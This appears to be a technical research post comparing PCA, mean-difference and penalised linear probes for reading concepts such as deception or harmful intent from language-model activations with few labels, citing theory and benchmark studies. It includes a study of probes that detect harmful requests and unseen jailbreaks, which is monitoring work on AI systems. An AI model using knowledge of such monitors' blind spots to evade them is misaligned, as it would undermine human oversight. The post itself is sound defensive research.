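Below the threshold, changing the method doesn't help unless we know something about v in advance. Feldman and colleagues note that if v is equally likely to point in any direction, no method can estimate it better than chance when θ is below √γ. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (2019) reports the same limit, even with unlimited computing time, when all entries of v have the same absolute value. Bayesian PCA has this limit too, because Bishop's prior has no preferred direction.

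The exception is a sparse direction v, with nearly all of its entries equal to zero. If v has at most on the order of √n nonzero entries, fast algorithms can find it below the PCA threshold. One of them, covariance thresholding, sets the small entries of the sample covariance matrix to zero before computing the leading eigenvector. This works because a sparse v concentrates its covariance in a few large entries. Feldman and colleagues explain that theorists suspect no fast algorithm can find v below the threshold when it has many more than √n nonzero entries.

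*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary PCA as poorly suited to data with fewer examples than dimensions. It also notes that the usual sparse versions require users to choose the strength of the sparsity penalty without labels to check it against. Its own version fits the components against worst-case disturbances of the compressed data, which produces a similar penalty with a default strength that adapts to the data.

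I doubt this helps much with activations. With n = 100, √n is 10, so the concept would have to be confined to roughly 10 of a layer's 4,096 coordinates. Researchers started looking for directions because single coordinates were hard to interpret.

### Very few examples in very many dimensions

The formulas above hold in the limit where n and d grow together. Another branch of the theory keeps n fixed while d grows, which may seem closer to the situation of a researcher with a few dozen examples. *A General Framework for Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (Shen, Shen and Marron, 2012) connects the two. In its framework, PCA's accuracy depends on the ratio d/(nℓ), so more examples and signal variance help, while more dimensions hurt. The leading component converges to v if this ratio goes to zero, and ends up at right angles to v if it goes to infinity.

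With n fixed, ℓ has to grow at least as fast as d for PCA to find anything. At the boundary, where d/ℓ approaches a constant c, the squared cosine stays random however large d becomes:

cos² = χ²ₙ / (χ²ₙ + c)

Here χ²ₙ is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom and mean n. With 10 examples in 4,096 dimensions and a direction with variance ℓ = 410, c is about 10. The squared cosine is then typically about 0.5, but it ranges from 0.28 to 0.65 across the middle 90% of samples. Two researchers who each collect 10 examples from the same network could therefore get components of quite different quality.

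Shen and colleagues report that when there are several strong directions and n is fixed, the leading components can converge to the right subspace without any single component converging to its own direction. The components are then mixtures of the true directions. This adds to the mixing that PCA produces when two concepts are not at right angles.

Fan and Wang (2015), in *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, let n grow but allow d/n to grow without bound. They build on an earlier result in which the squared cosine tends to

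cos² = ℓ / (ℓ + γ)

This formula is easy to misread because it has no threshold. At ℓ = 6 and γ = 40.96 it gives 0.13, while the fixed-ratio formula gives zero. They differ because this formula assumes signals that grow along with γ and are therefore far above √γ. At ℓ = 125 the two formulas nearly agree, giving 0.753 and 0.750. For a moderate signal and 100 examples, the fixed-ratio formula is the appropriate one.

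Fan and Wang's work also shows why γ alone does not determine how hard a problem is. In economics and finance, some factors affect nearly every variable, so the variance they add grows in proportion to d. If a concept shifted every coordinate of a layer by a similar amount, θ would also grow in proportion to d. Its ratio to the threshold √(d/n) would then grow with √d, making wider layers easier for PCA. If the total shift stayed the same as d grew, wider layers would be harder.

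### Why a linear probe fits any labels

A probe has a different problem. Suppose n is no larger than d + 1 and the activations are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. Append a 1 to each activation to account for the probe's offset. The n extended vectors (xᵢ, 1) are then linearly independent, so the equations

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

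have a solution for any numbers yᵢ whatsoever. If we set each yᵢ to +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, some w and b still reproduce every toss.

A linear probe on d = 4,096 dimensions can fit all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label 100 examples. It can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 examples and, by Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, half of all labellings of 2(d + 1), or 8,194, examples. Perfect training accuracy on a few dozen examples is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the concept.

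Logistic regression also has no best weights when the examples are separable. Once w and b separate the classes, doubling both moves every predicted probability closer to the correct label and improves the fit, so the weights grow until a penalty or an iteration limit stops them.

### What labels add on the same examples

To compare a labelled method with PCA, we need a model in which both look for the same direction. Take two equally large clusters, one with the concept and one without:

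xᵢ = yᵢ√θ v + εᵢ

The label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and the noise εᵢ has variance 1 in every direction. The cluster means are 2√θ apart. Without the labels, the activations have variance 1 + θ along v and 1 in every direction orthogonal to v, so applying PCA to them is exactly the spiked-model problem.

Half the mean difference is the average of yᵢxᵢ. In this average, the signal √θ v has the same sign in every term and survives in full. The noise averages to a random vector with variance 1/n in each of d directions, so its squared length is about d/n = γ, and it is nearly at right angles to v. This gives

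cos² = θ / (θ + γ)

The formula is implicit in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2019), which calculates the lowest possible classification error for this model. The paper also proves that when all labels are known, classifying new examples by the mean difference is optimal in the limit.

The comparison with PCA is our own, but it takes only one line of algebra. Dividing PCA's squared cosine by that of the mean difference gives

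1 − γ/θ²

PCA is therefore always worse than the mean difference on the same examples, and the gap depends on how far the signal is above the threshold. At the threshold, where θ² = γ, PCA recovers nothing. At twice the threshold it recovers three quarters as much as the mean difference, and at ten times the threshold it recovers 99% as much. The mean difference has no threshold, so even a weak signal gives a direction that is better than chance, though still poor.

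We can also ask how many unlabelled activations PCA needs to match n labelled ones. Setting the two squared cosines equal and solving for m gives

m/n = 1 + 1/θ + γ/θ²

with γ = d/n for the labelled set. For 100 labels in 4,096 dimensions, PCA needs about 150 unlabelled activations at θ = 10, 280 at θ = 5 and 4,300 at θ = 1. Labels are worth a lot per example when the signal is weak, but unlabelled activations are so cheap that even 4,300 of them may cost less than 100 careful labels.

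Wrong labels weaken the mean difference but don't affect PCA, which ignores labels. If each label is independently wrong with probability e, the wrong ones subtract signal, which multiplies the signal by 1 − 2e and leaves the noise the same. The n labels are then as useful as n(1 − 2e)² correct ones, so 100 labels are as useful as 64 correct ones at a 10% error rate and 36 at 20%. In our example with θ = 10, PCA overtakes the mean difference once about 13% of the labels are wrong. It never does at θ = 5, because it is below its threshold. *Asymptotic Bayes risk of semi-supervised learning with uncertain labeling* (2024) studies a similar model in which each label is given as a probability, which may suit concepts like deception, where annotators are often unsure.

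#### Other sources of variation

So far, only the concept and noise have varied. Suppose the topic of the text adds a variance of 100 along a direction at right angles to v, and topic is unrelated to the labels. PCA's leading component will now point towards topic. The mean difference averages over topics, so topic adds only 100/n = 1 to the γ in its formula. At θ = 5, the mean difference's squared cosine falls from 0.109 to 0.106.

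This robustness disappears if topic is correlated with the labels. When most deceptive examples are about money and most honest ones are about sport, the mean difference includes the difference between the two topics. Collecting more examples of the same kind won't remove that topic difference, which is a good reason to use contrast pairs.

### What a penalty does to a probe

The usual advice for a probe with too few labels is a stronger penalty on the length of w. In the two-cluster model we can follow what this does. A least-squares probe with penalty strength ρ has weights

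w = (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + ρI)⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

As ρ grows, the first factor approaches I/ρ, and the direction of w approaches that of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is the mean-difference direction when the classes have equal size. Logistic regression behaves the same way, because a very strong penalty keeps all its predicted probabilities close to one half and so gives every example nearly equal weight in w. The mean difference is therefore the limit of a penalised probe as the penalty grows, and by Lelarge and Miolane's result no weaker penalty can do better in this model.

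At the other extreme is the probe with no penalty. When d exceeds n, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and standard software for least squares returns the shortest one. To find its direction, write w as a multiple of v plus a remainder at right angles to v, and choose the multiple that makes the whole vector as short as possible while fitting every label. For large n and d we get

cos² = [θ / (θ + γ)] × (1 − 1/γ)

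The extra factor is the cost of fitting the noise in each example exactly. It works out as follows for θ = 5 in 4,096 dimensions:

| Labelled examples | Mean difference | Least-squares probe without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,190 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 2,048 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

With 100 labels, the unpenalised probe is almost as good as the mean difference (0.106 against 0.109). It peaks at about 1,190 labels, then gets worse as n approaches d, because fitting the labels exactly then requires a very long weight vector. Most of the damage from overfitting therefore occurs when n is close to d. With a few dozen labels, the main problem is that they contain too little information about v, and a penalty can't add any.

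The mean difference also overfits, even though it isn't trained, and it perfectly separates the examples used to compute it. Each training example contributed its own noise to the average, which adds about γ = 41 to its score on the correct side. At θ = 5, training examples score about 46 on average and new ones score 5, with a standard deviation of about 6.8 for both. With random labels, training examples would still score about 41. Separating the training examples perfectly is no evidence for any of these directions, so researchers need to test each direction on examples they did not use to compute it.

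The mean difference is no longer optimal when the noise is larger in some directions than in others. A probe with a moderate penalty can learn to avoid the noisy directions, which the mean difference cannot do.

### 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions

The next table combines these results for n = 100 and γ = 40.96. The third column gives the sample eigenvalue, which is (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ), or the noise edge if the signal is below the threshold. The last two columns give the squared cosine between the true direction and two estimates of it, the PCA direction found without labels and the mean difference found using labels.

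| Signal θ | Distance between cluster means | Largest sample eigenvalue | PCA | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 54.8 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 56.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 17.5 | 8.4 | 61.8 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 92.8 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 124 | 22.3 | 166 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The zero in the first row is a limit, and an actual sample would give a small positive number.

Even at the weakest of these signals, θ = 5, the cluster means are 4.5 noise standard deviations apart. Someone who knew v could classify 98.7% of new examples correctly, but PCA on 100 activations does no better than guessing.

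The 100 activations simply don't contain much of v. The share of v's squared length that lies within their span is about

(1 + θ) / (θ + γ)

At θ = 0, this is n/d = 2.4%, the same as for a random subspace. At θ = 5 it is 13%, the most any method can reach if it builds its direction from these 100 activations alone. The mean difference reaches 11%, close to that maximum.

A direction can still classify well when it is mostly noise. Classifying a new example by the sign of its projection on an estimated direction has an accuracy of Φ(√(θ cos²)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the mean difference, this is 77% at θ = 5 and 92% at θ = 10, compared with 86% for PCA at θ = 10. At θ = 17.5, the mean difference reaches 98.9%, although 70% of its squared length is unrelated to the concept. Noise in thousands of irrelevant directions largely averages out in a projection, but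 not in steering, which would add the irrelevant parts to the activation. This may be one reason directions that predict well sometimes steer badly.

#### Adding unlabelled activations

Suppose the researcher also has 100,000 unlabelled activations. Then γ = 0.041, PCA's threshold is θ = 0.20, and its squared cosine at θ = 5 is 0.99. Labelling all 100,000 activations would raise this only to 0.992, so the case for PCA is very strong here. Labels are needed only to decide which end of the direction means "concept present", and at θ = 5 a single labelled example identifies the correct end 98.7% of the time.

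This works only if the concept is the leading source of variance, or if the researcher uses more labels to find it among the other components. The activations also have to be independent, and 100,000 tokens from 200 transcripts are not independent.

The concept must also be common enough for PCA to find it, because a rare one adds little variance. If the cluster means stay 4.5 standard deviations apart, PCA's squared cosine with 100,000 activations is 0.97 when 10% of them show the concept and 0.66 when 2% do. At 1%, θ is 0.198, below the threshold of 0.202, so PCA finds nothing, even though 1,000 of the activations show the concept. By contrast, 50 labelled examples with the concept and 50 without give a squared cosine of 0.11. A method that searches for rare large values instead of variance could also find such a direction.

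Lelarge and Miolane also cover the mixed case, in which a fraction η of the examples have labels and the rest do not. Setting the derivative of their formula to zero gives an equation for the best achievable squared cosine q:

q/(1 − q) = (θ/γ) [η + (1 − η)R(qθ)]

Here γ is d divided by the total number of examples. R is the share of an unknown label's variance that the activation explains, given how well we know the direction. R is 0 when we know nothing about the direction and approaches 1 when the clusters are easy to tell apart, so each unlabelled example counts as a fraction R of a labelled one.

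The equation also explains the threshold. Without labels, η = 0, and for small q, R(qθ) is about qθ, so the right-hand side is about (θ²/γ)q. A slight hint of the direction lets us guess the labels slightly better than chance, and we can use those guesses to re-estimate the direction. The new estimate is better than the initial hint only if θ² exceeds γ. A few real labels provide a starting point that doesn't depend on this feedback.

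We solved the equation numerically for 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled activations at θ = 5. The labels alone give a squared cosine of 0.11, and PCA on all 1,000 activations gives 0.46. The best possible combination of the two gives 0.51, and labelling every activation would give 0.55. So most of the benefit comes from the unlabelled activations, and the labels add a little.

Lelarge and Miolane find that combining labelled and unlabelled data clearly beats using either alone only in a narrow range around the threshold. Unlabelled data adds almost nothing to the labels when the clusters overlap heavily, and does nearly as well as a fully labelled set when they overlap little. They also find that the first few labels reduce the error much more than later ones. They warn that in practice a researcher with very few labels has none left over for choosing settings such as the penalty strength.

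### Which real directions ARD discards

In the 100-activation example, the components with sample eigenvalues between the noise edge at 55 and Bishop's ARD threshold at 166 are real, but ARD discards them. At θ = 50, for instance, the sample eigenvalue is 93, the squared cosine is 0.54, and projecting on the component would classify new examples almost perfectly.

The components ARD keeps are well estimated. An eigenvalue of 166 corresponds to θ = 124 and a squared cosine of 0.75. This squared cosine would be nearly the same in other examples with large γ, because the ARD threshold is then about 4γ, a signal needs θ of about 3γ to reach it, and the squared cosine at that point is 3/4. So when dimensions far outnumber examples, ARD keeps a direction only if at least about three quarters of its squared length lies along the true direction. That might suit a researcher who wants a few trustworthy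 directions, but one looking for a weak concept would lose it at this step, and should keep more components and use the labels to choose among them.

Bishop's rule probably shouldn't be called the Bayesian answer. *On Bayesian PCA* (Nakajima, Sugiyama and Babacan, 2011) examines versions of the method that, like Bishop's algorithm, estimate a single best value for each loading. If such a version also learns the prior's variances from the data, its objective is unbounded, and the best solution is always to set every component to zero. Bishop's penalty is unbounded because it contains the logarithm of each column's length, which goes to minus infinity as the column shrinks to zero. The components his algorithm keeps must therefore be local solutions, which it reaches because it starts from long columns.

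Variational Bayesian PCA avoids this by keeping a distribution over the loadings. Nakajima, Tomioka and colleagues, in *Perfect Dimensionality Recovery by Variational Bayesian PCA*, derive its threshold exactly. In our notation, a component survives if its eigenvalue is at least

1 + γ + √γ (κ + 1/κ)

times the noise variance. The number κ is larger than 1 and solves

ln(1 + κ/√γ)/(κ/√γ) + ln(1 + κ√γ)/(κ√γ) = 1

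With κ = 1 the threshold would equal the noise edge. In our example κ is about 2.73, which puts the threshold at 62, much closer to the noise edge at 55 than to Bishop's threshold at 166. The weakest signal it keeps has θ = 17.5, compared with 6.4 at the noise edge and 124 under Bishop's rule.

Even 62 is higher than necessary. Nakajima and colleagues note that if the noise variance is known, keeping everything above the noise edge works better than variational PCA, which discards real signals between that edge and its own higher threshold. They think variational PCA has the advantage in the usual case, where the noise variance must be estimated from the same data. Their formulas keep this estimate above zero, while Bishop's estimate can collapse to zero when his method starts with too many columns.

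They also give a condition under which the method finds the true rank in the limit of large matrices. If our example had five real directions, the weakest would need a θ of at least about 21 to meet it. They tested the condition on simulated matrices with 200 rows or columns. The narrowest was 20 by 200, which corresponds to 20 examples in 200 dimensions. The condition held approximately but was slightly stricter than necessary. The method assumes equal noise in every direction, which was true of the simulated data.

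## Experiments that vary labels, label noise and rank on frozen activations

The formulas for PCA and the mean difference assume one concept and equal noise in every direction. Real activations may satisfy neither assumption, so we also need to count errors on real networks. In the experiments below, researchers record activations from a network with fixed ("frozen") weights and vary only the probe, its labels or the number of components it receives.

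### A rank sweep under label noise

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, tested whether a probe does better on the leading principal components than on all dimensions. They used three image-recognition networks. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 have d = 512 in the layer before the final classifier, and EfficientNet-B0 has d = 1,280. The task was to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cat or aeroplane.

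They recorded activations for 5,000 training images and fitted PCA to them without labels. Then they replaced a fixed share of the training labels with random wrong classes. For each rank from 2 up to d, they trained a logistic regression on the leading components and measured its accuracy on 10,000 correctly labelled test images. They ran everything with three random seeds.

A probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to fit wrong labels, whatever the inputs are. To separate this effect from any benefit of PCA itself, Wang and Zhang also projected the activations onto the same number of random orthogonal directions.

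With correct labels, dropping PCA components raised probe accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 40% of labels wrong, the accuracy of a probe on all 1,280 EfficientNet-B0 dimensions fell from 88.8% to 49.0%, but a probe on about 60 components reached 85.0%. The gains were smaller for ResNet-18 (64.0% to 76.7%) and VGG-16 (60.4% to 73.2%). Random projections achieved roughly 40–75% of PCA's gain. For EfficientNet-B0, they achieved 27 of the 36 points, so most of that gain came from giving the probe fewer inputs.

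PCA's ordering of components still helped. To find out why, Wang and Zhang projected the average activation of each class onto every component and squared the result, which measures how much each component separates the classes. The first 40 components accounted for at least 98.5% of this separation in all three networks, and the first 9 to 11 accounted for 90%. Ten class averages can differ in at most nine dimensions, so PCA had nearly isolated the dimensions that separate the classes, without using labels. The data made this easy, because the photographs probably differ mainly in the kind of object they show. A rare concept in ordinary text would be harder to isolate because it isn't the main thing that varies.

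The benefit was weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At 20% label noise, the full-rank probe was still best. The gain was 1.7 points at 40% noise and 4.3 points at 60%, where accuracy rose from 28.7% to 33.0%.

These experiments test the effect of wrong labels more than that of having few labels, because with 5,000 examples γ is only 0.10 for the two smaller networks and 0.26 for EfficientNet-B0. All the networks are convolutional. The wrong labels are random, whereas human annotators tend to repeat the same mistakes.

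For ResNet-18, the best rank was 512 with correct labels, about 60 with 20% label noise and about 40 with 40% noise. The activations were of the same kind each time, and only the labels got worse. Bayesian PCA doesn't use labels, so it would return the same rank in all three cases. No automatic rule that uses only activations can find the best rank for a probe, because that rank also depends on the quality and number of the labels.

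### A tuned penalty does as well

The full-rank probe in these comparisons was trained with a penalty on the length of its weights, but only at the software's default strength, C = 1. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. Wang and Zhang therefore ran a second comparison, training on 4,000 images with noisy labels and using 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose the rank, the penalty or both. The table gives the test accuracy.

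| Network | Wrong labels | Full rank, C = 1 | PCA, C = 1 | PCA, tuned C | Full rank, tuned C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 72.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 61.4 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 69.1 | 75.5 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 58.2 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 69.9 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 87.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 50.2 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

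The tuned full-rank probe performs best in every row. PCA alone improves on the default probe by 6.1 to 33.9 points, and tuning the penalty alone by 8.4 to 35.7 points. In this setting, the gain from ordinary regularisation is therefore 5% to 38% larger than the gain from PCA. Wang and Zhang recommend the rank sweep only as a diagnostic for overfitting.

The "PCA, tuned C" column is as much as 2.7 points below the tuned full-rank probe. A search over every combination of rank and penalty would include that probe, so it shouldn't fall that far behind. Wang and Zhang seem to have chosen the rank first, at the default penalty, and then tuned the penalty for that rank. If so, we can't tell from this column whether tuning both together would beat tuning the penalty alone.

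It makes sense that the two methods give similar results. Take a least-squares probe with penalty strength ρ, trained on n centred activations, and write its weights in terms of the principal components. The penalty multiplies the unpenalised weight along component i by

nλᵢ / (nλᵢ + ρ)

where λᵢ is the variance along that component. PCA truncation multiplies the same weight by 1 for the leading components and by 0 for the rest. A component for which nλᵢ is ten times ρ keeps 91% of its weight, and one for which it is a tenth of ρ keeps 9%. The penalty is therefore a gradual version of the PCA cutoff, applied in the same order. It has the advantage that a low-variance component with useful information still contributes a little. Logistic regression doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it behaves in a similar way.

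#### What the default penalty means

Papers differ in whether they tune the penalty. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fixes C = 1 for probes that separate correct from incorrect medical answers, while *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tunes the penalty on a separate development set. A claim that PCA beats logistic regression is much weaker if the logistic regression's penalty wasn't tuned.

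The same value of C also gives different strengths of regularisation in different studies. The standard software minimises ‖w‖²/2 plus C times the sum of the errors over all examples, so adding examples weakens the penalty on ‖w‖² relative to the average error. With C = 1, the penalty is 100 times weaker for 5,000 examples than for 50. Multiplying all the activations by ten also has the same effect as multiplying C by 100.

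A researcher with a few dozen labels cannot spare 1,000 correct ones for tuning, but the validation labels don't have to be perfect. If a share η of them is randomly wrong and there are ten classes, a probe with true accuracy a agrees with the labels at a rate of

(1 − η)a + (η/9)(1 − a)

At η = 0.4 this is 0.044 + 0.556a. It still rises with a, so the best probe would also score highest on a large enough set of noisy validation labels. But the differences between probes shrink by almost half, so it takes about three times as many labels to detect them. The formula also fails if annotators make systematic mistakes that a probe can learn.

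### 113 datasets with 2 to 1,024 examples

The benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues is much closer to the problem of scarce labels. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. These activations have d = 3,584 dimensions, more than the number of training examples at all 20 sizes they tested, from 2 to 1,024.

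The study compared five standard methods: logistic regression with a tuned L2 penalty, PCA regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. PCA regression reduces the activations to between 1 and 100 components, then fits a logistic regression to them without a penalty. Each method had 10 candidate settings.

They also tested probes on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They ranked the SAE's directions by how much their average activity differed between the two classes in the training examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They used ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope, so these probes indirectly drew on billions of unlabelled tokens.

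For each dataset and training size, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its AUC on at least 100 test examples. They did this once with the five standard methods and once with the SAE probes added. This imitates a researcher who can choose any available method but cannot look at the test set.

Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any training size. In a direct comparison, logistic regression also had a higher average AUC than SAE probes when data was scarce. With up to 1,024 examples and balanced classes, SAE probes beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. The main findings also held for Llama-3.1-8B.

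The evidence on PCA is less direct. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five standard methods when data was plentiful, so a tuned penalty usually beat a tuned number of components. The comparison across training sizes included PCA regression both with and without SAE probes, so the difference doesn't show how much PCA contributed. A side experiment on 60 of the datasets joined the top 20 principal components of every token into one long input. On a test of physical common sense, a probe on this input had an AUC of 0.541, compared with 0.885 for the ordinary last-token probe. But the joined input can have thousands of entries for a long text, so the low AUC may be due more to joining tokens than to PCA.

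#### Choosing a method with few labels

Very small training sets make it hard to tune any method's settings, including the rank in PCA. With three or fewer examples, Kantamneni and colleagues had to choose settings by AUC on the training examples. With 4 to 12 examples, they repeatedly held out two, and with 13 to 128 they used six-fold cross-validation. At the smallest sizes, most methods had a perfect validation AUC. The researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probes, so these were often selected without being better.

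By a rough calculation, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.10 with 10 positive and 10 negative examples, and about 0.04 with 50 of each. Probes tested on the same examples share some of this error, but differences of a few hundredths are still too small to detect. A researcher with 20 labels is probably better off fixing a strong penalty in advance than searching over ranks and penalties.

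#### Wrong labels and changed inputs

Kantamneni and colleagues also flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels at random. They did not trust the corrupted validation labels to choose a method, so they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe on 128 directions. Logistic regression was better on average, and the SAE probe did worse as the noise increased. Learning the basis without labels again did not protect the probe, this time from random flips.

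CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, contains real labelling errors. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, a single SAE direction that responds to ungrammatical text did much better than logistic regression, which had apparently learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

However, the two had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the SAE direction must have done worse where the vote and the label agreed. It can still be useful, because a direction found without labels makes different errors from a probe and can reveal labels worth checking.

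Changing the inputs after training hurt the SAE probes more than logistic regression, which generally did better across the eight tasks. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary prompts and tested them on altered ones, such as prompts translated into another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best SAE direction was easy to name but narrower than its name suggested. Its AUC was 0.99 in English and 0.64 on the French version, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

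### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to practical safety work. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful requests. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to bypass the model's refusals. The out-of-distribution test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous text in capital letters.

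The plain linear probe did better than the SAE probes on the out-of-distribution test, with an AUC of 0.999 there and 1.0 on validation prompts. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful directions should have less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. A probe on a single SAE direction could not fit the training data. Probes on five or more directions came close to the linear probe on validation prompts but did distinctly worse on out-of-distribution prompts. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap.

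The SAE had discarded information, which was part of the problem. When the researchers trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by the original SAE, AUC fell by 0.002 on ordinary test prompts and by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set. PCA truncation carries the same risk because a concept can lie partly in the discarded components, and a test on in-distribution data may not reveal the loss.

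The SAEs did help clean the data. One of the directions that best separated the classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

This study used 4,046 training examples, slightly more than the model's 3,584 dimensions, and a concept that was easy to read from the activations. It is strong evidence against the claim that unsupervised directions automatically generalise better, but it does not show which method is best with 40 examples.

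### How many components a probe needs

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) used PCA to examine how much of a concept survives in the leading components when labels are plentiful. They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit a visible symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The researchers asked whether these probabilities, called the belief, can be read from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B as it processes the sequence.

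Their probe uses PCA to reduce the 2,048-dimensional activations of one layer to k components, then predicts the belief from those components with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the weights' squared length). For each Markov model, they generated 4,096 sequences and used 80% for training. They can compute the correct belief exactly, so labels are plentiful and free of noise.

For a model with three hidden states, nine components were enough for good predictions in the first few layers and in layers 20 to 26, but not in between. With 243 components, the belief was almost perfectly readable from layer 1 onward. Dai and colleagues increased the rank in powers of the number of states, so the minimum number of components needed could lie between the values they tested.

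Three probabilities that add up to one have only two free values, so two directions in activation space are enough to read the belief linearly. The success at k = 243 shows that the subspace PCA found contains two such directions. In the middle layers, though, the nine components with the most variance did not capture enough of them; the belief was spread over many components with smaller variance.

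A probe on nine components is easy to fit with few labels, but in some layers those components miss much of the concept. Using 243 components captures the concept but gives the probe more weights than 100 labels can determine. The image networks were easier because 40 components held nearly all the class signal. The number needed depends on the concept and the layer, so no single rank suits every case. A penalty again avoids having to either keep or drop each component entirely.

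### Probes with a handful of positive examples

Sometimes only one class is rare. A developer may have ten recorded cases of a bad behaviour and millions of ordinary conversations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives its conclusion in its title. It compares linear, SAE and attention probes with a simple cosine probe, which needs no training. If ā⁺ and ā⁻ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples, the cosine probe scores a new activation a by

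cos(a, ā⁺) − cos(a, ā⁻)

When the two averages have about the same length, this is the projection of a on the mean difference, divided by a constant times the length of a. A method close to the mean difference is a sensible choice here because the mean difference does well in theory when labels are scarce.

According to the theory, adding negatives to a balanced set can at most halve the noise variance. With n⁺ positives and n⁻ negatives, half the mean difference has noise variance (1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻)/4 in each direction. This is 1/20 for ten positives and ten negatives, and 1/40 for ten positives and unlimited negatives, the same as for a balanced set of 40 examples. In the two-cluster model with d = 4,096 and a signal strength of θ = 10, the extra negatives raise the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91. At θ = 50, the AUC is close to 1 with or without them, so whether ten positives are enough depends mainly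 on how strongly the network represents the concept.

In a failed experiment, Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a language model's activations contain information about a path the model did not choose in a small graph puzzle. The activations came from Gemma-4-31B-it (d = 5,376), and the probes had at most 2,625 training cases. Four auxiliary probes trained to identify states along the two paths scored 0.80–0.93 in training but only 0.24–0.31 on new puzzles.

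This looks like overfitting, and the number of cases overstates the amount of data because the cases came from 226 families of puzzles, each with up to 16 variants of one original. The probes were low-rank and trained with a penalty, so neither measure guarantees good results. But Sion does not attribute the gap to a single cause, and later checks found a fault in how the probes represented the possible answers, so more labels might not have helped.

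### Probes that report their uncertainty

A Bayesian probe applies the idea behind Bayesian PCA to the labelled problem. It puts a Gaussian prior with variance τ² on each weight and uses the labels to calculate a posterior distribution over weight vectors. Ordinary penalised logistic regression returns only the most probable weight vector under this posterior, and its setting C equals τ².

This also shows why C = 1, the default, is a weak penalty. If every dimension of an activation has a variance of 1 and d = 4,096, the scores w · x have a standard deviation of √4,096 = 64 under the prior. A score of 5 gives a probability above 99%, so a probe drawn from this prior is almost certain about nearly every example before it is fitted to any labels.

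With 100 labels, the full posterior would equal the prior outside the span of the 100 examples, where about 97.6% of the squared length of a new, noise-like activation lies. With a narrower prior that gives scores a standard deviation of 5, the part of the score that the labels cannot determine has a variance of about s² = 24.4.

Averaging the predicted probability over this uncertainty is approximately the same as dividing the score m by

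√(1 + πs²/8)

which is about 3.25 here. An ordinary probe with a score of 3 would report a probability of 95%. The Bayesian probe would report about 72%, or less if we also counted the uncertainty within the span. That is a more honest answer from 100 examples, and useful to someone who must decide which cases to send to a human.

A Bayesian probe would hardly improve the ranking of cases, as measured by AUC. The components of new activations outside the span of the training examples have similar lengths, so the probe divides all the scores by about the same number. Like an ordinary penalised probe, it also cannot recover any part of the concept's direction that lies outside that span.

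Its more practical advantage may be that the researcher can set the penalty without holding out any examples, by choosing τ² to maximize the marginal likelihood of the labels, just as Minka uses marginal likelihood to choose the rank of PCA. With 20 or 50 labels, that could matter more than the choice between PCA and a full-rank probe. The calculation assumes that the prior and the logistic model are reasonable, and systematic labelling errors would also distort it.

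### PCA on more activations than labels

In their sweep, Wang and Zhang fitted PCA only on the activations of the probe's training examples. The 113-dataset benchmark appears to have done the same, judging by its limit on the number of components. When PCA is fitted this way, a penalty can do nearly everything that truncation does, because both rank directions by their variance in the same sample.

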